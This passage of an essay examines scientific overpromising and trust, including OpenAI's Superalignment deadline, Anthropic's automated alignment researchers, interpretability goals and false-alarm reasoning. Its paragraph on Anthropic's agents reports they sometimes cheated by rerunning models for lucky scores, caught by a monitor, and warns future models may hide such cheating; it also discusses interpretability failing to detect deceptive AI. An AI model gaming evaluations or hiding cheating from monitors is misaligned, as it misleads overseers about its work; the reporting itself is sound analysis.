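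In a writing guide, the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, states that there is "a real risk" of further erosion in trust if promises fall short. It cites their paper for this claim, although they had questioned the claim and asked for evidence.

NORC has used its General Social Survey since 1973 to ask Americans how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a feature article, reports that the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80 per cent for 50 years. That period includes the missed deadline for conquering cancer, both slumps known as AI winters, and the end of the Human Brain Project. The share with "a great deal" of confidence fell sharply in 2022, but some of that fall may come from a change in method. NORC interviewed people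 face to face until 2004, later added telephone interviews, and moved largely online during the pandemic.

Pew Research Center (2026) asks a slightly different question, about how much confidence people have in various groups to act in the public's best interests. The table combines those who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The figures for scientists before 2022 come from trend tables published with an earlier survey (Pew Research Center, 2024).

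| Survey | Confidence in scientists | Confidence in the military |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 76% | 79% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 83% |
| November–December 2021 | 78% | 74% |
| September–October 2023 | 73% | 74% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 76% |

Confidence in scientists fell by 14 points between April 2020 and 2023, after rising by 11 points over the previous four years. By October 2025 it was back to about its level before that rise. Confidence in the military, which had not promised cures, fell by 9 points between April 2020 and 2023, and confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell too. The decline was mostly one that affected institutions in general, and the pandemic is a much more likely explanation for the rest than missed research deadlines. *Eroding Confidence in Knowledge-Based U.S. Institutions*, a paper for a 2026 conference, also treats COVID-19 as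 the turning point.

Politics matters more to trust in scientists than any promise that researchers have tracked. In October 2025, 90 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, according to Pew Research Center. The gap has been growing for a long time. *The widening political divide over science*, which uses the General Social Survey up to 2024, finds falling confidence among conservatives, Republicans and people who regularly attend religious services. Broken promises would explain this pattern only if they disappointed Republicans far more than Democrats, but unmet promises about cancer, for example, affect voters of both parties.

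These surveys measure general trust in scientists, though, so they could miss real damage to one field. A person who feels cheated by nanomedicine might still say that scientists in general mean well. The surveys are good evidence that the famous broken promises didn't destroy confidence in science as a whole, but they provide little evidence about confidence in particular fields such as neuroscience or AI.

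Surveys about single fields would help, but a low score wouldn't identify the cause. In 2024 Americans rated AI scientists as less competent and less trustworthy than scientists in general, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists credibility slips*, although AI was then delivering more than most people had expected. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the centre, attributed the result to the field being new and carrying both promise and peril. Her explanation suggests that people can distrust a field because they fear it will succeed.

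### What experiments show

*Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* reports an experiment, which can identify a cause in a way that a survey cannot. Participants saw a social media post about a scientific study. Half saw only the findings, and the other half also saw language about what people ought to do. The researchers expected the added language to lower trust in science, but the average trust score was 3.72 in both groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −0.06 to 0.05. Ratings of the scientist and of the research also hardly differed.

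The result is precise, but it concerns a different fault, telling people what to do. Like overpromising, this goes beyond the findings, but it makes no claim that could later prove false. The result suggests that one post from a scientist who oversteps has little effect on trust in science generally. It doesn't show what happens after twenty years of announcements about cures.

To test the effect of promises directly, researchers would need to give one group a confident forecast and another a cautious forecast for the same project, then tell both groups some weeks later that it had failed. They would then ask participants how much they trust the speaker, the field and science as a whole, and how willing they are to fund the next project. Adding two more groups who are told that the project succeeded would show whether success leads people to forgive exaggeration. The experiment would not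 measure the effect of hearing such promises for decades, so a null result would be weaker evidence that broken promises do no harm than a large drop would be that they do.

The benefits of exaggeration are less certain than its users may think. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* compared British universities' 2011 press releases with the papers they described. A third or more of the releases gave stronger advice or made stronger claims than the papers did. News stories based on the exaggerated releases were much more likely to exaggerate too, but in this sample those releases won no more coverage than the accurate ones.

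Public trust and funding can also change independently. The Trump administration cut federal science funding in 2025, although 84 per cent of Americans viewed federal investment in science favourably, according to a Pew survey reported by Scientific American (2026). A budget cut is therefore weak evidence that the public has lost trust in science, and public trust does little to prevent cuts.

### Who pays

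The people who make the promises usually face the fewest consequences for breaking them. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* describes "promise entrepreneurs" who typically avoid being held to account, partly because attention has moved on by the time the evidence arrives. Andrew von Eschenbach had left the National Cancer Institute long before his 2015 deadline, and DARPA's timetable had no names on it.

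Henry Markram is the main exception. Just over two years after the EU chose the Human Brain Project, its board voted to dissolve the committee through which he helped run it. He had made the promise under his own name and was still in charge when hundreds of experts objected. Few promoters are in that position, and most could avoid it by leaving their projects.

Working scientists are more exposed because they stay in the field. Some of Hans Moravec's colleagues lost most of their contract money in the 1970s, though they had helped write the inflated proposals. A student who joined an AI laboratory in 1986 had made no such promises, but might have finished a doctorate just as DARPA lost interest. It is unclear how many people left the field for that reason, and anecdotes are a poor substitute for a count. A count would also have to allow for people who left because their companies failed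 when cheaper workstations replaced their hardware.

Researchers in neighbouring fields can lose out even while people still believe the promise. In a study Cramer co-wrote, Dutch newspapers gave quantum physics, astrophysics and a few other branches of physics far more attention than those branches' research output could explain. If press coverage influences funders, physicists in other branches lose money because of claims they never made. Something similar happened to the cognitive neuroscientists whom Markram's project dropped, and to Drexler, whose ideas gave the nanotechnology programme part of its appeal.

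Patients have the most to lose from overpromising, because they often can't undo a decision based on an inflated claim, while a funder can correct its mistake in the next budget. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* (2025) warns that exaggeration about stem cells can mislead patients and research participants. Someone with advanced cancer who joins a trial because of such a claim may give up another treatment, or time at home.

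Taxpayers' losses are smaller than they look, because the right comparison is with what else the money could have done. Suppose a programme promises ten useful results and produces six. If the best alternative would have produced five, taxpayers were misled but came out ahead. If it would have produced eight, they lost two results, and would have done so even if the programme had promised only six. No one knows what the best alternative to any of the four programmes would have produced.

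The funding agencies have done fairly well. The National Cancer Institute's budget is far larger than in 1971, and DARPA kept its money by moving it from machine intelligence to high performance computing. The European Commission fared worse. Wolfgang Marquardt's committee blamed both the Commission and the Human Brain Project's leaders for raising unrealistic expectations, though it was the leaders who lost their positions.

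### Losing control instead of money

A programme can keep its whole budget and still lose the freedom to decide how to spend it. This loss is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in appropriations tables and may come years after the promise.

The Human Brain Project is the best example of researchers losing control over their work. The EU kept paying, but outsiders persuaded the project early on to change its management and scientific aims. At DARPA, the loss of control took longer. Four years after AI researchers helped write the 1983 plan, a mathematician with other interests was deciding which of their projects would continue.

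Oversight was not always a punishment for broken promises. Congress imposed regular outside reviews on the nanotechnology programme in 2003, before any of the large promises had fallen due, in the same act that authorised more money for it. Robert Cooper's milestones were also a condition of funding. The claims made by promoters of the War on Cancer instead won the National Cancer Institute the right to send its budget straight to the president, and the institute kept that right after 1976 passed without a cure.

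Earmarks, which reserve money for a named purpose, can both help and weaken a programme. In 2022, temporary payments under the Cures Act made up about a quarter of the BRAIN Initiative's budget. A year later, after Congress had cut the initiative's base funding, they made up two-thirds. The earmark protected that money from other demands on the NIH, but it left the programme's managers dependent on a payment schedule they couldn't change.

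A loss of control can be worse than a budget cut, depending on how the research turns out. A centre that loses a tenth of its budget can drop its weakest project and carry on. If its funder ties half the budget to one milestone, and the scientists learn in the second year that the milestone was a mistake, they may have to spend the next three years working towards it anyway. Kahn objected to research timetables for roughly this reason. Funders who respond to disappointment by demanding more specific commitments may also get more overpromising, because applicants then have to name results and dates that nobody can know.

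Outside control can also improve a programme. Marquardt's committee pushed the Human Brain Project towards shared computing tools, which are among the project's main legacies. Markram lost his influence, but many of the protesting neuroscientists got much of what they asked for.

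## Promises to solve AI alignment by a date

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set the best-known deadline in AI safety, for research it planned to fund itself. On 5 July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years, until July 2027, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI also pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

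### The goal and the pledge

Leike and Sutskever qualified their goal more than Sidney Farber or Henry Markram had. They called it "incredibly ambitious", wrote that they were "not guaranteed to succeed", and admitted that they had no way of controlling a superintelligent AI. They were optimistic because some ideas had done well in preliminary experiments and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. They set a goal and made a hopeful forecast, so it would be unfair to quote them in 2027 as having broken a promise to solve alignment. But the forecast looks too hopeful for the evidence. They explained that existing methods depend on people supervising the AI and "will not scale to superintelligence", so their early experiments could not show that four years would be enough.

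They also said who would judge whether they had succeeded, which nobody had done for the conquest of cancer. They wrote in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that they had solved it. But they did not say what evidence would be enough, and researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is may well disagree about whether somebody has made it safe.

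The computing pledge was a plainer promise, because OpenAI could keep it just by deciding to. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20 per cent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The actual amount depended on the wording. OpenAI had offered a fifth of the computing power "secured to date", over four years. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could have expected a fifth of everything OpenAI acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its capacity every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. A fifth of its first-year capacity would be 20 units, while a fifth of its fourth-year capacity would be 160.

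| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment in year four | Share of OpenAI's capacity that year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 2.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, spread over four years | 5 | 0.6% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has by then | 160 | 20% |

The announcement was also a job advertisement. Leike and Sutskever invited machine learning experts with no alignment experience to move into the field, so researchers were the people they most needed to persuade. A large supply of computing power was presumably part of the attraction.

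### The end of the team

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Jeremy Kahn, Fortune, 2024) cites about half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said it never received that share. They said the quarterly budget gave the team far less, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

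On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its pledge in May 2024. It had written that it expected other teams to contribute to the work, so a defender could count their computing power too. But OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, and closing the team made this defence harder. Jeremy Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike publicly supported part of their account, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

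The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

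The deadline is less than a year away, and nobody has convinced both of the communities Leike and Sutskever named that the problem is solved. If July 2027 passes without a solution, it will be hard to tell whether four years was ever realistic, because the team worked for only ten months and without most of the equipment it was promised.

The damage to credibility so far has fallen mainly on OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The computing pledge was only one possible reason for such distrust, as former employees were also angry about exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Alignment research as a whole doesn't seem to have suffered, because funders have since given it much larger sums.

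### An AI system that does the research

Leike and Sutskever did not plan to work out by hand how to align a superintelligence. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then have it do most of the work. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, the host introduced this system as a "trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher". The plan had four steps:

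1. Train the system to do alignment research. People can't judge all of its work unaided, so other AI systems help them find mistakes.
2. Check the result, using software that searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model.
3. Check the checks, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the software catches them.
4. Run many copies of the system to align a more capable successor, and repeat.

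An automated researcher is attractive because people only have to align something roughly as capable as themselves. The main difficulty is that they also have to trust its work. If it proposes a training method to make models lie less often, researchers can train a model that way and count the lies. But they can't yet test whether a future model will stay honest after it has become much more intelligent than its examiners. An automated researcher that is wrong or dishonest about this could pass the error on to every successor.

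### Anthropic's automated researchers

After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, where researchers have built limited versions of such a system. For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), they gave nine copies of the company's Claude model a problem that Leike's old team had studied. A weak model has to train a stronger one, much as people would have to train a superintelligence. The score is 0 if the strong model is no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it can.

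Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new mathematics problems (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). But it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. The researchers wrote that they had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score and that most alignment problems "aren't nearly as neat".

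*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and being tricked by users into helping with something harmful. For each kind, five Claude agents read earlier research, proposed a method, spent about half an hour training a small, freely available model, and checked its scores on several standard tests. They then tried again, continuing for up to two days.

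The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40 to 85 out of 100 has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent. A method received no overall credit if its score on any one test did not improve. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on larger models.

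That is good evidence that AI agents can find useful fixes when the tests are already written. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the project paid its human researchers. Their win over 28 human researchers is less impressive than it sounds, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

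Anthropic's summary overstates one result from its researchers' report. In the summary, Anthropic claims that fixes for all ten failures improved the scores "without degrading capabilities". But in the report, scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers used samples so small that a method could lose about 11 points and still pass, and they wrote that their check could rule out a collapse but not certify that nothing had changed.

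The test closest to the 2023 plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5's result is striking for about 2,400 training examples, although it had been trying to improve the score on that same audit. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, a much smaller difference than a person supervising a superintelligence would face.

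The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal it.

Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had tests so that they could measure success, and they say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to check. The 2023 plan depends on that kind of research. The work at Anthropic makes the first step of the plan look more plausible than it did when Leike and Sutskever announced it, but provides little support for their deadline.

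### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set another date, this one for interpretability research, which tries to understand a model by examining its internal workings. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". The headline of Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, made this sound like full understanding, though the article described the goal accurately.

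In the same essay, Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for a patient. This forecast covers more advanced models, and perhaps more kinds of problem, than his company's goal of reliably detecting most problems, but it isn't obvious how else the two differ. If they are close, Amodei set his company a deadline at least three years earlier than the date he was willing to bet on.

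He wanted to hurry because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he seems to have chosen the date at least partly based on when people would need the tool. That is a better reason than a national anniversary, but it isn't evidence that researchers can finish in time.

The evidence he did give was mixed. Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts inside a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. They had also hidden a flaw in a model and asked teams to find it. Several did, some with interpretability tools. The exercise was useful, but finding one planted flaw is much easier than finding most of the flaws that arise unintentionally.

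Amodei urged other companies and academics to do more of this research, but he wasn't asking for a grant. He also wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China, partly to buy time, and to require companies to disclose their safety practices.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He used to accept the argument that a deceptive AI can give whatever answers its examiners want but should find it harder to fake its internal processes. He now thinks that looking inside has equally serious problems. Models store many concepts on top of one another, and the tools for separating them make errors, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't be confident that there is none. Nanda expects interpretability to be a valuable safeguard alongside others,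 such as reading a model's written reasoning. But he doesn't expect it to be highly reliable, which he tentatively defined as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Nanda and Amodei could both turn out to be right. A tool that finds eight of a model's ten serious flaws has detected most of them, but nobody should conclude that the model is safe. Nanda added a note that Amodei had claimed less than Nanda first thought, and said he was not very confident in his own forecast.

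By late 2026 the goal looked difficult to meet. After investigating security incidents involving its models that year, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and that reliably identifying the most worrying behaviour at that stage "remains challenging". This is indirect evidence, because such checks include much more than interpretability. Amodei's "by 2027" could also mean the end of that year. Meanwhile, interpretability has helped correct models' behaviour. In the August study, Claude reduced flattery partly by adjusting a model's internal representations while that model wrote its own training examples.

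### How recipients describe the new money

Funding for AI safety grew quickly in 2026, but the organisations receiving it have been more careful about dates than OpenAI was in 2023. In July, Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced a $160 million grant. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution gave no date for a solution. It said it would use the money to "accelerate progress towards higher-confidence alignment", or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

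This is an honest description of research, since a well-supported negative result can save other people years of work. Cancer researchers would have benefited from such a result about nanoparticles long before 2016. But the description also makes failure hard to recognise. If Resolution makes progress, it has succeeded, and if it runs into serious obstacles, it can say it has found out why the problem is hard, so it would clearly have failed only if it produced neither progress nor an explanation.

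Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions concern what goes into the research, whereas Robert Cooper's milestones at DARPA concerned results. Resolution's staff did set themselves a loose test of results, writing that they would seek larger sums from other funders "once we demonstrate success" in using AI to speed up alignment research, but they did not define success there.

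Resolution's staff call aligning superintelligence "the project of our time" and think it might arrive in the next few years. A reader may conclude from this that Resolution hopes to solve alignment within those years. The staff have not promised that, but their urgent language could still raise expectations that a careful statement of goals does not.

The British government has made even narrower claims. On 24 October 2026 it announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury wrote in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the wider package "strengthens Britain's ability to manage those risks". The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding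 of the risks from advanced AI, and that it also develops and tests ways to reduce them.

Much of this work is testing, so not all of the £120 million is for alignment. The AI Security Institute's main alignment fund was worth just over £15 million at its launch, according to *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and £27 million when the Institute announced its first 60 grants. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that the fund exists to "accelerate progress" and warns that methods which work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow".

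The boldest claim in the October package came from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who said that a new biosecurity laboratory would "ensure Britain leads the world in AI safety and security". This is a claim about national standing. If ministers fell short of it, that would be a different kind of failure from leaving alignment unsolved.

### Funders who already share the concern

Mary Lasker spent years trying to persuade politicians who had many other uses for the money. Resolution's funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, was already paying for AI safety research. According to Pirate Wires (2026), it confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". A donor who already believes the problem is urgent doesn't need the promise of a solution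 by a certain year to get interested, which is probably one reason Resolution's staff could write so cautiously.

Such a donor can also be a weaker check on the work once it is funded. When the cancer programme disappointed people, reporters criticised it on television and the General Accounting Office examined its survival figures. A private foundation doesn't have to hold hearings or publish its doubts. Its staff may also share the researchers' assumptions, so they could take a lack of progress as proof that the problem is harder than they thought and deserves more money. They might be right, so it is hard for an outsider to object.

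Specialists at a foundation are better able than most members of Congress to discount exaggerated claims, and they can stop funding a project without passing a law. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. If it lost confidence in Resolution, the effect could be faster and more severe than anything Congress did to the National Cancer Institute.

OpenAI both made the Superalignment promise and controlled the resources for keeping it. The public had no vote on how the company used its chips, so employees provided the check by resigning or talking to reporters. The exit agreements made this riskier, although Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the threat to take back shares and was changing the documents. A company can also benefit commercially from reports that alignment research is going well. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat by releasing their software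 for researchers elsewhere to try.

Companies now also fund some outside research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project for work on reducing risks from misaligned AI. The grants go through a government institute, so someone other than OpenAI has a say in whether the research was worthwhile.

Britain's £120 million is taxpayers' money, so it comes closest to the American cases. But techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had already asked for the increase in its budget submission, and welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Industry support may protect the Institute from cuts for a while, but a future chancellor can still ask what the money bought. The Institute could answer with a list of the models it tested and the flaws it found, which would be much easier than showing how much closer anyone had come to solving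 alignment.

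## How a failed warning differs from a failed promise

Andrew von Eschenbach's goal of ending death from cancer by 2015 had a deadline, so anyone could see that it had failed. Warnings seldom fail so clearly. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam may burst, and ten years later the dam is still standing. She may have been wrong, the town may have repaired the dam because of her warning, or the dam may still be unsafe and the storm that would break it hasn't come yet. Even a dam with a 5 per cent chance of bursting each year has a 60 per cent chance of surviving for ten years.

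To find out whether the engineer's warning was wrong or led to repairs that prevented a flood, the town would have to look at its repair records, or at similar dams that nobody repaired. Few people will do that, so the town may blame her for an expensive false alarm even if she saved it. A researcher who promised a cure and found one can introduce the patients who recovered, but the engineer can only point to the absence of a flood.

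Someone warning about a dam could protect herself by saying only that it will burst one day. Nobody could prove her wrong, but the council would have no reason to repair it this year instead of next. If she estimates the chance at 5 per cent a year, she puts her reputation at more risk, but the council can compare her figure with the cost of repairs.

### When a warning is worth acting on

If a precaution prevents the whole loss, it pays on average when:

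probability × loss > cost of acting

The lowest probability worth acting on is the cost of acting divided by the loss. If the cost is a hundredth of the loss, the threshold is 1 per cent, and if it is a tenth, 10 per cent.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has used this reasoning to ask how often a sensible person should cry wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, she argues, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She also points out that the boy in the fable was lying, while people now say "crying wolf" about anyone whose honest alarm came to nothing. She thinks fear of this accusation keeps people quiet about real risks.

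Grace's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the person who calls for help and the people who come have the same amount to lose. One reader objected that they often don't. In the reader's example, the shepherd stands to lose a hundred times the cost of turning out, and his neighbours only ten times. If the chance of a wolf is 5 per cent, their sums come out differently:

| | Cost of turning out | Loss if the wolf attacks | Average loss prevented | Worth turning out? |
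|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | 1 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Neighbour | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | No |

The shepherd who calls and the neighbour who stays in bed are both right. The reader feared that after twenty such calls, nobody would come to the twenty-first, even if there was a wolf.

This is a good objection to shouting "Wolf!" at every level of risk, but not to warning people. If the shepherd said "5 per cent", his neighbours could stay at home and still come when he said "50 per cent". He could also pay them to come. A neighbour loses 0.5 on average by turning out and the shepherd gains 4, so a payment could leave both better off.

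Warnings can impose large costs on the people who receive them. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth about $2.7 billion a year. Forecasters also have to consider whether people will believe the next warning. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, cites earlier work suggesting that the thresholds weather services use make sense only if false alarms reduce trust. US tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings and now miss more storms as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

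Grace's own remedy is to record people's predictions and score them. This works well for someone who gives a hundred separate warnings of 5 per cent each. If the figures are accurate, about five should come true, and the chance that none do is less than 1 per cent. Scoring works badly for a disaster that could happen only once, because nobody will ever have a hundred comparable warnings to score.

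Some evidence supports the fear Grace describes. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. Their willingness to warn society averaged 4.56 on a seven-point scale if their names would be public and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Another of the studies suggests they had reason to worry, since even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the disaster didn't follow. Warners got less blame if they had said the disaster was unlikely.

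Unlike grant applicants, who have an incentive to promise too much, these participants had an incentive to warn too little. But the participants were imagining a situation, and most had nothing to gain by speaking up. Advocates who need support for their cause may have a lot to gain from warning, as Robert Cooper did when he used the Japanese threat to sell Strategic Computing.

### How much belief to lose after a false alarm

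A listener who has heard about a danger for years without seeing it should usually believe in it less, and it is possible to work out how much less. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk is 5 per cent a year and that there is no risk at all. If the risk is real, the chance of 20 quiet years is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. If there is no risk, 20 quiet years are certain. So after 20 quiet years:

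belief in the risk = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 1) ≈ 26 per cent

This person's belief has fallen by almost half, and keeping it at 50 per cent would be a mistake. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, by Kat Woods, rightly tells readers not to "over-update" when a catastrophe fails to arrive, but 20 years without one are still a reason to lower the estimate.

The listener's estimate of next year's risk has fallen from 2.5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, which is still above the shepherd's threshold of 1 per cent. Someone with that threshold should keep taking precautions until 28 quiet years have passed. For someone with the neighbour's threshold of 10 per cent, the precautions were never worthwhile.

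The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people often lose far too much belief in a warning when the harm doesn't occur. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try a new drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander's point is that a warning that "this will happen eventually, and it might be now" is not proved wrong each time nothing happens.

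He also compares two theories about Western weapons for Ukraine. One is that each new type of weapon carries a 2 per cent chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, and the other is that the chance is zero. For someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear attack should lower belief in the first only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. Commentators who said the warnings had been "proven wrong" treated those three deliveries as much stronger evidence than they were.

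The doctor's case is stronger still, because the danger grows with the dose. Suppose the patient plans to take ten doses, each larger than the last, and considers two theories equally likely. Under the doctor's theory, the drug becomes lethal at one of the ten doses, and each is equally likely to be the first lethal one. Under the other, all ten are safe. At the start, the chance that the first dose kills is 5 per cent. After five safe doses, the patient should lower the probability of the doctor's theory from 50 per cent to 33. But if that theory is right, the drug must turn lethal within the remaining five doses, so the chance that the next one kills is a fifth of 33 per cent, or nearly 7 per cent. The next dose is therefore riskier than the first, even though the patient has good reason to trust the doctor's theory less.

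This reasoning requires some confidence that the danger is real and getting closer. People have that confidence with drugs, since even water is toxic in large enough amounts. But in many disputes the two sides disagree about whether the danger is real and getting closer, and someone who warns of it by assuming that it is can explain away any number of years without harm.

Alexander accepts a limit of this kind. He imagines a pundit who warns before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. There is no reason for that risk to rise with each election, so her listeners should start to discount her warnings, quickly if she put the chance at 98 per cent and slowly if she put it at 2 per cent. Those who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf disagree with the advocates' defenders partly about whether AI is more like the drug or the elections.

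### Do people ignore tornado warnings after false alarms?

These calculations show how people should respond to false alarms. Tornado warnings are useful for studying how people actually respond, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place.

The largest estimate of a false-alarm effect comes from the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), who analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's proportion of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent, after allowing for differences such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. They did not observe who took shelter, so they could only infer that people had stopped heeding warnings.

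Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 households by telephone in areas that had recently had a tornado or a warning. Where a county's proportion of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower.

The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. In most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false, yet about 65 per cent of people rated how common false alarms were at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. People's impressions did not match the true figure for their county and did not predict what they did. This is strange if false alarms make people complacent, because those who thought false alarms were common should have been more complacent than the rest. The counties may have differed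 in some other way, which would be hard to detect with only 17 weather events in the sample. The researchers themselves urged "significant caution" about the result.

Four years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states and found that a county's actual proportion of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38 per cent said they would second-guess them.

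The two surveys differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the previous few weeks, while Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado that people may have remembered less well. In the southeastern counties, false alarms also made up about 87 per cent of warnings on average, and around 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning over five years had been false. If trust falls mainly as false alarms go from rare to common, a survey of places where nearly all warnings are false could miss the decline.

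Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 students decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted road that froze cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent. Some students received advice with more false alarms than others. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), nine extra false alarms, which raised the proportion of false alarms from 64 to 68 per cent, made students less likely to follow the advice. But LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

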